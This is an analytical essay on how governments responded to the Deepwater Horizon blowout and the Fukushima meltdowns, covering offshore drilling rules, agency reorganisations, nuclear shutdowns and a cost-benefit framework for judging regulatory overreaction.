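On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and the well beneath it leaked oil for almost three months. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling, broke up the agency that regulated it and wrote stricter rules. Later administrations revised those rules, much as they did EPA's rule on chemical accidents, though the latest changes involve far less money. In July 2026 the department merged the leasing and safety agencies that it had separated after the spill.

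### From tankers to deep water

The Exxon Valdez spill ended Congress's fourteen-year deadlock over oil spills, but the ship was a tanker, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 dealt mainly with tankers. It required new tankers to have double hulls and gradually phased out old ones without them. It did much less about drilling. The Act required offshore companies to clean up whatever they spilled, but generally limited their liability for other damage, such as lost fishing income, to $75 million.

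The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*, the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which MMS staff testified. Twenty-two of the hearings between 1982 and 1995 dealt substantially with the regulation of drilling, but only one did between 1996 and 2009, and it was mostly about wells on land.

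Companies were moving into deeper water during those years. In 1995 Congress waived royalties, the payments companies owe for oil from public property, on many new leases in more than 200 metres of water. Record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998. Carrigan found that every offshore law Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 aimed mainly to increase exploration or revenue.

The safety record seemed to justify this, but it was weak evidence about wells a mile down because companies had built up much of it in shallower water. Federal offshore operations spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, less than a third of what they had spilled in the ten years before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

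### The blowout

BP had finished drilling the Macondo well and was preparing to leave it until it could start production. Halliburton, a contractor, had pumped cement to the bottom to seal in the oil and gas. Heavy drilling mud had also been holding them down, and on April 20 the crew began replacing it with lighter seawater. That left the cement, which had failed, as the main barrier.

The National Academies' *Recommendations from Key Reports* (2023) summarises the findings of the lawyers for Obama's commission on the disaster. Some of Halliburton's tests had shown that the cement mix was unstable. A pressure test that day clearly showed oil and gas leaking into the well, but BP's supervisors accepted an implausible explanation from crew members employed by Transocean, the rig's owner. The crew then missed further signs during the last hour. By the time they activated the blowout preventer,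 a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, gas had already passed it and was rising towards the rig. The preventer also failed to seal the well, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped it in July, roughly 20 times as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled.

The lawyers traced all the technical failures to bad management by the three companies. BP kept changing its plans until the last minute. Transocean had recently had a similar near miss on another well but had not told this crew what it learned, much as Babcock & Wilcox had failed to warn its customers before Three Mile Island. The lawyers also criticised the government. MMS's rules had little relevance to the problems that caused the blowout, and its staff lacked the training to judge whether such a well was safe.

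### Nine months without a new deepwater permit

At the end of May the Interior Department stopped companies from drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water for six months, to give the commission time to investigate. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order as too broad. In July the department issued a second order, which was based on the type of blowout preventer a rig used and stopped mostly the same wells. The department lifted that order in October, but companies then had to meet new requirements and did not receive the first deepwater permit until the end of February 2011.

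The suspension probably cost more in the short run than any other part of the government's response, and much of the cost fell on companies and workers who had nothing to do with the accident. Federal officials estimated in September 2010 that six months without deepwater drilling would reduce operators' spending by about $1.8 billion and temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. But the delay gave the department bargaining power, because a company paying for an idle rig had good reason to meet new requirements quickly.

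The department's hurry also caused legal trouble. It issued its first new safety requirements in June as a notice to companies, without the public comment period the law requires, and the New Orleans court threw the notice out in October. By then the department had an emergency rule ready to replace it. The rule required more testing of blowout preventers and made companies have engineers and independent experts check their well designs and control equipment.

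### Did breaking up the regulator address the failure?

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered that MMS be split into three. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would lease the seabed, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would enforce safety rules, and a third office would collect the revenue. The argument was that an agency that earned money from drilling would be reluctant to restrict it. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds for the department, and the administration later asked for $91 million more to finish the split and strengthen oversight. Companies were to pay $25 million of that in inspection fees.

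Carrigan argues that dividing MMS changed very little. The revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff around New Orleans, and the two groups had trouble sharing data. In MMS's best-known scandal, a small group of revenue employees accepted gifts from oil companies, and two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Members of Congress had proposed several reorganisations before the spill, mostly because MMS was failing to collect all the royalties it was owed. None of their bills would have broken it up, and one would have merged it with the office that managed drilling on land.

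The leasing and safety staff had worked closely together before the split, and they continued to do so afterward, in the same New Orleans office and on the same computer system. A task force identified 49 ways the two bureaus depended on each other and made sure they would still share information.

Carrigan defends the reorganisation partly because it did so little. He points out how quickly concern about drilling rose and fell:

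| Measure | Before the blowout | At the peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on offshore oil or gas in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* | 20 in March 2010 | Over 200 in May 2010 | Approaching the usual level by August 2010 |
| Gallup poll on energy production against the environment | Energy ahead by 7 points in March 2010 | Environment ahead by 16 points in May 2010 | Energy ahead by 9 points in March 2011 |
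| Hearings on regulation with testimony from MMS or its successors | 1 in 1996–2009 | 13 in 2010 | 3 in 2012 |

A drastic reform adopted in May 2010 would have committed the country to preferences that most people no longer held by March 2011. In Carrigan's view, a mostly symbolic reform satisfied the demand for action and left the government free to decide later what it wanted. He and Cary Coglianese have warned elsewhere about hasty reforms.

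This argument assumes that people returned to a considered judgment, but they may have forgotten the blowout. Before April 2010, many people probably supported drilling because they believed, like Obama, that modern rigs rarely spilled. The blowout was evidence against that belief. Fading news coverage does not show that anybody weighed that evidence and decided the risk was acceptable.

Walter Cruickshank, who worked for offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson (2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*) that giving safety its own bureau also meant a safety official automatically attended regular meetings with the department's political leaders. Before the division, offshore safety had mostly come up only after an incident.

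Carrigan's research gives some general support to separating an agency's missions. According to a Cato Institute review of his book *Structured to Fail*, he studied the government's ratings of 1,062 federal programmes and found that regulators with several missions scored 32% lower on average than others. However, the executive branch was rating its own programmes, and Carrigan concludes that conflicting goals alone did not cause MMS's failure. Separating the missions may have been sensible, but it could not by itself give inspectors the expertise they had lacked at Macondo.

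### The rules on management and equipment

The requirement that best matched the causes of the blowout had been under development for years. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, had published a voluntary standard for managing offshore safety. MMS had worked with API on the idea since the early 1990s and started preparing a rule in 2006. In October 2010 the Interior Department made the standard compulsory and gave companies until November 2011 to comply.

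Each company had to identify the hazards of its operations and plan how to control them, much as OSHA had required of chemical plants since 1992. A second rule, in 2013, added independent audits and gave workers the authority to stop dangerous operations. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) calls compulsory safety management potentially the most significant reform after the blowout.

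It is also hard to enforce. An inspector can test whether a valve closes, but a company can have a good written procedure for last-minute changes and still ignore it on the rig. Ten years after the blowout, audits showed progress, but companies' commitment to the system remained uneven. Doubts also remained about whether workers felt free to stop a job or report a problem.

The rules on equipment took longer. BSEE published its Well Control Rule in April 2016, six years after the explosion. The rule raised standards for blowout preventers and well design and set a minimum safety margin for well pressure during drilling. Companies also had to monitor some operations in real time and report preventer failures.

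BSEE expected the rule to cost companies about $890 million over ten years, or $89 million a year. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. If that was the cost to society, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one such blowout every 730 years. BP's total included large fines, which are transfers of money and not a measure of harm. But even if the true damage was a quarter as much, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one blowout about every 180 years.

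Better blowout preventers would mainly have reduced the pollution at Macondo. By the time the crew activated theirs, it was too late to stop the explosion. The rule's requirements on well design and monitoring had a better chance of saving lives, because they dealt with earlier stages of the accident.

### What Congress left undone

Congress passed no major law on drilling safety after Deepwater Horizon. In 1989 it could revive an oil spill bill it had debated for years, but in 2010 its existing bills on MMS were mostly about collecting royalties. The presidential commission did not publish its recommendations until January 2011, when newspapers and voters had largely turned to other issues. The House passed a bill in July 2010 that would have written the division of MMS into law, but the bill was never enacted. The division therefore rested on Salazar's order, which a later secretary could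 reverse.

The commission also asked Congress to raise the limit on liability significantly. Senate Democrats had already tried in May 2010 to raise it from $75 million to $10 billion, but Republicans blocked them, arguing that only the largest companies could then afford to drill. In 2014 the Interior Department raised the limit to about $134 million, but only to adjust it for inflation.

BP agreed to pay more than the liability limit, so its victims did not depend on a change in the law. The limit matters more when a company is deciding how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a spill that would do $5 billion of damage, not counting the clean-up, and could halve that chance for $10 million a year. The precaution would be worth $25 million a year to society, but if the company's liability stops at $134 million, the precaution would save the company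 only about $670,000 a year. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, which gives it more reason to be careful, but only if the government could prove the negligence or violation afterwards.

Congress also left whistleblower protection as it was and did not create the regular industry funding that the commission had wanted for the regulators.

### Three revisions of the Well Control Rule

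Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* cites reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers from the 2016 rule by the time it published a revision in May 2019, during President Trump's first term. The revision gave companies more flexibility over the pressure margin and real-time monitoring but left most of the original requirements in place.

The Biden administration tightened the rule again in August 2023. Companies had to start analysing a preventer failure within 90 days rather than 120 and report it directly to BSEE, even if they already reported it to an outside organisation that collected the data for the agency. They also had to send BSEE the qualifications of the independent experts who certified their equipment.

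BSEE proposed to loosen all three requirements in February 2026 and estimated that this would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years (Federal Register, 2026). BP had been paying more than that a day to hire the Deepwater Horizon. The savings are also small compared with the amount in dispute between EPA and its critics over the chemical accident rule, which is more than $200 million a year.

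A separate proposal in the Federal Register, which could matter more, would revise the 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including its requirements for monitoring blowout preventers. Not every planned change would loosen the rules. In its regulatory agenda, BSEE (2025) proposed updating the safety management requirements to API's 2019 standard and adding provisions on cybersecurity.

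### A smaller, reunited agency

The regulators have changed more than the text of the rules. According to Northey and Stevenson, BOEM and BSEE employed about 1,500 full-time staff under Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration proposed to cut the number to 874. It also asked for 42% less funding. These figures include people who worked on leasing and offshore wind, so they do not show how many safety inspectors left. But the head of BSEE's Alaska office wrote in a public comment that its staffing was "below sustainable levels", and the administration put him on leave after the press reported the comment.

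Congress may not have wanted cuts that deep. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026) reports that the House's spending bill would have reduced BOEM's budget by 20% and BSEE's by 11%. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Congress that he wanted "more inspectors" and that the aim of centralising support staff was to get more people into the jobs that mattered.

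In April 2026 Burgum announced he would merge the two bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. An offshore industry association told AP that having two overlapping agencies caused inconsistencies and delays (*Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). Burgum signed the order on July 10, two days after senior Democrats had asked GAO to investigate the plan. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the regulators after the spill warned of trouble for safety oversight.

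The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps the revenue office separate. It attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to the companies rather than to MMS's structure, which is close to Carrigan's view. It omits the commission lawyers' finding that MMS's rules and training were inadequate. A merged agency could still put safety first, and Cruickshank thinks it will if its leaders want it to. But it will have to oversee more lease sales and a new seabed mining industry with fewer people than BOEM and BSEE had under Biden.

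### The accident record

Nobody can yet tell from major accidents whether the reforms worked. No American offshore well has caused a comparable spill since 2010, but such spills were already very rare. Suppose one would have happened every 40 years on average under the old rules, and the new rules halved that risk. The chance of going 16 years without one would be about 67% under the old rules and 82% under the new rules, so the absence of a spill since 2010 is only weak evidence that the reforms worked.

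Smaller incidents are common enough to provide more evidence, but the industry has been slow to share data on them. BSEE funds SafeOCS, a programme that collects companies' reports of incidents and near misses. By July 2022 its voluntary participants accounted for 92% of offshore production but were a small share of the companies working offshore. Workers rarely send in reports themselves. The aviation programme that SafeOCS is modelled on receives about 100,000 reports a year, and the National Academies point out that people who report to it have legal protections that offshore workers lack.

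World Oil's *Offshore oil and gas risk management improved, but still lacking* (2023) reports that a National Academies committee found considerable improvement in risk management at most companies in the Gulf. The committee also found that progress was uneven and that critical gaps remained. These findings are a judgment about companies' practices, not a measured fall in accidents.

### What the industry built for itself

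In March 2011 API announced a Center for Offshore Safety, modelled on organisations such as the nuclear industry's INPO. The center develops good practice and accredits safety auditors. The presidential commission had wanted it to be independent of API, but API houses it, and companies can drill without joining. Its members accounted for about 60% of offshore production by 2023, after the center cut its membership fee to attract smaller companies.

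The industry's largest investment was in equipment for stopping a leak. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell initially committed $1 billion to what became the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps capping equipment ready for its members. Other operators formed a second group, now called HWCG. This spending was only partly voluntary, because companies had to show they could contain a blowout before the government would let them resume deepwater drilling. Noble Energy got the first permit after the suspension by relying on HWCG's equipment.

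Both groups were still operating in 2023. The companies had already paid for most of the equipment, and any of them might need it, so they had little to gain from giving it up. A quick cap could greatly reduce a spill. Macondo leaked for 87 days. If it had leaked at a steady rate and a ready-made cap had stopped it after two weeks, about 790,000 barrels would have escaped instead of 4.9 million. The smaller spill would still have been three times the size of the Exxon Valdez spill, and capping the well would not have prevented the explosion that killed the 11 workers.

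## Fukushima and the charge of overreaction

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Governments responded very differently. Japan let its whole nuclear fleet go idle, and Germany sped up an existing plan to abandon nuclear power. The United States kept its reactors running but made their owners buy portable pumps and generators. Several economists have since argued that the Japanese and German responses caused more deaths than the radiation did.

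### What killed people

The operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat, as it had at Three Mile Island. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid. Less than an hour later, waves of about 14 metres flooded the site, including the basements that held most of the emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but had not raised its defences.

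The earthquake and tsunami killed about 18,500 people, counting those still missing, and most of them drowned. Radiation has killed few people, if any. The UN's scientific committee on radiation found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to their exposure, though the Japanese government has compensated the family of one plant worker who died of lung cancer. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

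The evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. By March 2015, the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation. Most of the dead were old or already ill, and they died from interrupted care, exhaustion and repeated moves between shelters.

### Would staying have been safer?

The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave, and about 150,000 people eventually left their homes. At Futaba Hospital and a nearby nursing home, more than 40 patients died after a chaotic evacuation in which some spent hours on buses without medical care.

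Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed the residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city just north of the plant. The residents' death rate after the evacuation was 2.7 times what it had been before. The rate varied greatly between homes, and the distance travelled made no clear difference, which suggests that preparation and care mattered more.

Michio Murakami and colleagues (2015) compared the hasty evacuation of three nursing homes with the alternatives by estimating the total days of life expectancy lost. They put the loss from the actual evacuation at about 11,000 days. If the homes had waited three months and moved people carefully, radiation would have caused a loss of about 27 days. If everyone had stayed and received 20 millisieverts, the limit the government used when deciding which further areas to evacuate, the loss would have been about 1,100 days. At 100 millisieverts,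 it would have been 5,800 days.

The comparison assumes that a care home could have kept running, but in March 2011 lorry drivers refused to enter Minamisoma, and food, fuel and medicine ran short. It also concerns very frail people. A healthy child faces little danger from a bus ride and has many decades in which to develop cancer, so the same calculation for a family could favour evacuation.

Ian Waddington, Philip Thomas and colleagues (2017) looked at the whole population. They weighed the life expectancy people gained by relocating against what a society at Japan's income level would normally spend for such a gain, and concluded that relocation was not justified for anybody. In the worst-affected town, residents who stayed would have lost less than three months of life expectancy on average.

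These calculations rely on doses that scientists worked out afterwards. While the reactors were out of control, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. Given what officials knew, ordering people out of the immediate area was reasonable. The lack of a workable plan for hospitals is harder to defend, as is keeping people away for years after the doses had become clear.

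### Japan's idle fleet

Japan's reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident without a law requiring it. Each reactor has to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and local governments would not agree to restarts. Thirty-seven of the country's 54 reactors were running when the earthquake struck, and none were by May 2012. Two at the Ohi plant ran for about a year from July 2012, and no other reactor restarted until August 2015.

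By then a restart also required approval under new safety standards. According to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026), these standards, in force since 2013, made companies strengthen their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest plant, the defences include a seawall 15 metres above sea level, equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions and several backup power sources. TEPCO has spent nearly ¥1.2 trillion ($7.4 billion) on safety there since 2011, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*.

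The idle reactors cost much more than the seawalls. Utilities replaced the reactors' output mainly with imported fuel, and the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88% in four years. The economy ministry estimated that replacement cost an average of ¥3.1 trillion a year in 2011–2014, or 0.65% of national income. Utilities passed much of this on to households after the government let them raise prices.

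### Cold homes and the price of electricity

Neidell and colleagues set out to find whether dearer electricity led people to heat their homes less and die of cold. They used monthly data for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Each region had a single utility, and some utilities had relied on nuclear power much more than others, so prices rose by different amounts at different times:

| Region | Nuclear share of electricity in 2010 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
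|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

When electricity prices rose 10%, households used about 3% less two months later, after they had seen a bill. Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at 15–19°C. A 10% higher price added about another 0.01%, making a freezing hour about a third more deadly. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease, as one would expect from cold.

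On these figures, higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities over four years. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the authors put the national total at over 4,500, assuming that people elsewhere had similar weather and reacted the same way. In the abstract of a 2019 version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, they claimed that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The published article keeps this comparison but omits it from the abstract. The comparison depends on the national figure, because the evacuation deaths and projected radiation deaths total 1,362, slightly more than the estimate for the cities.

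The total is sensitive to how the calculation treats prices. It counts each year's increase only in the year it happened, although households in 2014 were still paying for the increases of 2012 and 2013. If the increases had been equal each year, counting them cumulatively would give about 3,200 deaths in the cities instead of 1,280. On the other hand, the calculation attributes the entire rise in prices to the shutdown. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear plants. High oil prices probably affected Okinawa more than other regions because it depended heavily on fossil fuels, but some of the increase elsewhere would have happened without the shutdown.

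Sapporo, in Hokkaido, also has an outsized influence because it has about 5% of the people in the sample but roughly 60% of their exposure to freezing hours. Many homes there burn kerosene or gas, so the price of electricity should matter less. Leaving Hokkaido out makes the estimated effect of prices on deaths in freezing weather larger, but it would also remove many of the freezing hours that the total depends on.

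The results for slightly warmer weather, between 0 and 4°C, are the most awkward. Hours in this range also raised the death rate, so higher electricity prices should have made them deadlier, but the estimate suggests that higher prices made them less deadly. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the paper's total excludes it. But the cities had five times as many hours in this range as below freezing, and taken literally, the estimate would more than cancel the 1,280 deaths.

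Expensive heating still probably killed people. The effect in freezing weather remains after checks for air pollution and for the small number of cities, and American research has found that cheaper gas heating reduces winter deaths. The national death toll is much less certain.

Energy-saving campaigns after the shutdown, as well as higher prices, led people to use less power. A study by He and Tanaka, which Neidell and colleagues cite, found that these campaigns also raised mortality, but on hot days, when people went without air conditioning.

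### Germany's faster exit

Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with the plants' operators in June 2001 to phase out nuclear power gradually, according to Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026). Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, months before the accident. Within days of the accident, she suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. Two weeks later, a state election in Baden-Württemberg, long a stronghold of her party, brought a Green premier to power. That summer the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close eight of Germany's 17 reactors permanently and the rest by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

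Germany's response to Fukushima is the clearest case in which a nuclear accident drew attention to risks without providing new information about them. German reactors were not exposed to Pacific tsunamis, and the government's reactor safety experts found them better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission that Merkel appointed acknowledged that the accident had changed how people perceived the risks, not the risks themselves, but still recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within ten years.

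In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly records and machine learning to work out how each power plant responded to changes in demand, and then which plants would have run less if the closed reactors had still been operating. Coal plants and net imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers then used existing research on air pollution to estimate how many people died from the fine particles and other pollutants released by burning more coal.

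In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year and cost $12 billion a year in total, with the deaths accounting for over 70% of the cost. The published version lowers the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, covers all 17 reactors and also finds that the closures increased carbon emissions.

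The money figures depend on the value placed on a life. The 2019 numbers work out to about $7.6 million for each death. At $3 million each, the total would fall from $12 billion to about $7 billion. The estimates also assume that closing the reactors did not affect Germany's wind and solar output. If the closures persuaded politicians to support more renewable power, keeping the reactors open would have saved less coal than estimated. The cost of the extra carbon dioxide is uncertain too, because European power plants share a cap on emissions, so more coal in Germany could mean less elsewhere.

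Only much larger errors would reverse the conclusion. Even if the closures cost just €3 billion a year, they would have to remove about a 1.5% yearly chance of a €200 billion accident to be worthwhile. For about ten reactors, that means one such accident for every 670 years of operation by a single reactor, several times the worldwide rate of serious accidents. The paper concludes that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

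Taxpayers also paid the plants' owners. After the Constitutional Court ruled that the law had violated some of the owners' rights, the government agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

### Pumps and generators in the United States

An NRC task force published its recommendations four months after the accident, and in March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. The most important one required every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool if it lost all normal and emergency power indefinitely. In response, utilities added portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables. They also set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix that could send more equipment to any plant within 24 hours. The other orders required better gauges on used-fuel pools and more reliable vents on reactors similar to those at Fukushima.

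After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had already ordered plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, and many had bought portable pumps. It could avoid the cost test in its 1985 backfit rule by treating the main post-Fukushima order as necessary for adequate protection. The industry put its total spending at about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million a reactor. TEPCO has spent nearly twice that at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa alone, though Japanese plants face much greater danger from earthquakes.

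This response dealt directly with the loss of power that had melted the cores, and no reactor had to stay shut down for years while its owner complied. But the NRC weakened a later part of the programme. It had told utilities to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using modern methods, and at many sites the recalculated hazards exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand. NRC staff drafted a permanent rule that would have required utilities to protect the portable equipment against these higher hazards.

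In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to remove that requirement. The final rule made the main parts of the 2012 orders permanent but let utilities protect the equipment against the older estimates. The majority thought the staff had not justified a general requirement under the backfit rule, and preferred to deal with the new hazards plant by plant. Commissioner Jeff Baran objected that plants would be preparing for hazards that engineers had calculated decades earlier. He had a good point, because Fukushima's generators flooded when the tsunami exceeded the height the plant was designed for, and a flood larger than the older estimates could destroy the backup equipment too.

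### The case for caution

Comparing deaths from cold homes with deaths from radiation makes the Japanese nuclear shutdown look worse than it did in 2011. Neidell and colleagues treat the shutdown as an application of the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious risk before they have established how serious it is. They object that whatever replaces the risky activity carries risks too. But nobody in 2011 had measured how many people would die in cold homes, and so few people died from radiation partly because the wind happened to blow most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific.

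The accident also raised doubts about the safety of Japan's other reactors. If TEPCO had ignored an alarming tsunami estimate without the regulator stopping it, other companies might have done the same. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority that September.

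More recent events support this distrust. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data it supplied to get its Hamaoka plant restarted. The plant is on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* reports that in July the regulator accused the company of trying to cover up evidence after the investigation began. If restarts had depended on utilities' assurances alone, Hamaoka might have been running again.

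This is a good argument for checking each plant before it restarts, but it does not show that every plant had to stay closed for the years this took, or that the whole fleet had to be idle when the checks began. A faster review that began with the plants least exposed to tsunamis and earthquakes could have reduced the cost while keeping much of the protection. Germany's decision to close working reactors before coal plants is harder to justify on safety grounds, because Germany had found no comparable failure by its own regulator and coal was killing people there every year.

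Counting deaths also leaves out much of what people fear about nuclear power. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the accident, including compensation, decommissioning and decontamination, at over ¥20 trillion. Some former residents have never been able to go home. Neidell and colleagues acknowledge these losses and the unsolved problem of where to store used fuel. Closing a reactor does little about the waste it has already produced, but it prevents more.

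Voters may also reasonably accept higher bills to avoid a small chance of losing a whole region. Nearly every party in the German parliament supported the exit, and for years polls in Japan showed more people opposing restarts than supporting them. This support makes the decisions legitimate, but not necessarily well informed. Evacuated towns appear on television, but deaths from heart disease in cold flats or from years of breathing coal smoke appear only in mortality statistics, so few of the people who wanted the reactors closed could have known how the two harms compared.

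### Japan restarts, Germany regrets

Japan has largely abandoned its policy of reducing dependence on nuclear power. Nippon.com's *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* traces the change to a 2023 law that relaxed the 60-year limit on a reactor's operating life and a February 2025 energy plan that called for maximum use of existing plants. The government wants nuclear power to supply 20% of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%. In July 2026 it announced it also wanted to replace two to five reactors by the 2040s.

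The main reasons for restarting reactors are economic. Data centres need more electricity, and imported fuel is expensive. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that TEPCO's customers pay at least 10% more than those of Kansai Electric and Kyushu Electric, which have restarted more reactors. Hokkaido Electric expects to reopen its Tomari plant in 2027 and plans to cut household bills by 11% if it does.

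In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the accident. Equipment alarms interrupted the work twice, and commercial operation began on April 16. CNA reports that half the staff at the reactor had never worked at an operating plant. The electricity goes to the Tokyo area, but an accident would most harm the people of Niigata prefecture, where the plant is. Before the governor agreed to the restart, TEPCO promised ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs, and the national government offered to pay for evacuation routes.

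That brought the number of restarted reactors to 15. The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant* puts the number still operable at 33, so 21 of the original 54 will not run again. Public opinion remains divided. On September 14, Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart Hamaoka, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. Japan is ending the shutdown, which was by far the costlier part of its response, but keeping the stricter safety standards of 2013.

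German leaders have also changed their minds, but they have fewer options. In January 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz told a business audience in Dessau that leaving nuclear power had been "a serious strategic mistake", according to Brussels Signal's *Germany’s shut down of nuclear plants a ‘huge mistake’, says Merz* (2026). He complained about the lack of generating capacity and the cost of the transition to renewable energy, not about deaths from coal. Digi24's *Friedrich Merz* describes reviving the closed plants as unfeasible in the short term.

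Some former plant managers disagree. In June they wrote to the government that reactivating the reactors was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). But the owners have been dismantling the plants since they closed, and many of the people who ran them have retired or changed jobs. Japanese utilities maintained idle reactors for more than a decade, which was expensive but allowed a later government to turn them back on.

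## How to tell an overreaction from a justified correction

Critics have called Germany's nuclear exit, the 1962 drug amendments and many other responses to disasters overreactions. An expensive response can still be worth the money, so an overreaction here means a response that costs more than the harm policymakers could reasonably have expected it to prevent, given what they knew when they adopted it. Later events do not settle whether a response was an overreaction. A government that guards against an attack that never comes has not necessarily overreacted, just as a homeowner whose house never burns down has not wasted the insurance premium.

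The political scientist Moshe Maor studies "disproportionate policy response", a mismatch between what a policy costs and what it achieves. In *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, Maor says that overreactions impose costs without offsetting benefits, while underreactions produce a smaller net benefit than an alternative would have. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* also counts costs and benefits that people merely perceive, which makes overreaction partly a matter of interpretation. That describes well how people argue about a policy, but expected costs and benefits are a better guide to whether to adopt it.

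Some responses are instead misdirected or symbolic. A misdirected response does not address the cause of the disaster. For example, EPA's rule after the explosion in West, Texas, left ammonium nitrate off its list of covered chemicals. Such a rule may still do some good by preventing a different harm, which is why Peltzman judged the 1962 amendments by their effect on all new drugs. A symbolic response costs little and changes little, which is roughly Carrigan's view of the decision to break up the offshore drilling regulator.

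### The break-even calculation

Suppose a mandate costs C a year, and a disaster would cause a loss of L. If the mandate lowers the yearly probability of the disaster from p to q, it saves (p − q) × L a year on average. It is worth its cost if:

p − q > C/L

The right-hand side is the break-even risk reduction. For a mandate that costs $200 million a year and a disaster that would do $50 billion of damage, it is 0.4 percentage points a year, or one disaster prevented every 250 years. If the risk before the mandate was only 0.3% a year, the mandate could not pay for itself even if it eliminated the risk.

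The pumps and generators that American nuclear plants bought after Fukushima cost about $40 million a reactor. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, that is $2 million a year. If an accident would cost $200 billion, the equipment has to lower each reactor's yearly chance of an accident by at least 1 in 100,000 to be worth the money.

Both C and L are easy to understate. C should include any harm the response does, such as the deaths in cold homes that Neidell and colleagues attributed to Japan's nuclear shutdown. L should include lost homes and disrupted lives as well as deaths and repairs. People may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a ruinous one, as they do when they buy insurance. A mandate that costs slightly more than break-even is therefore not clearly an overreaction, but one that costs ten times break-even probably is.

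### How much one accident should change the estimate

Nobody can observe p directly, and an accident is evidence about it. As an illustration, suppose regulators' evidence is equivalent to one serious accident in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Another accident then happens within the next 500 reactor-years. If accidents occur at a constant average rate, a standard Bayesian method is to add the new accidents to the old ones and the new years to the old ones:

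(1 + 1) / (10,000 + 500) = 1.9 in 10,000

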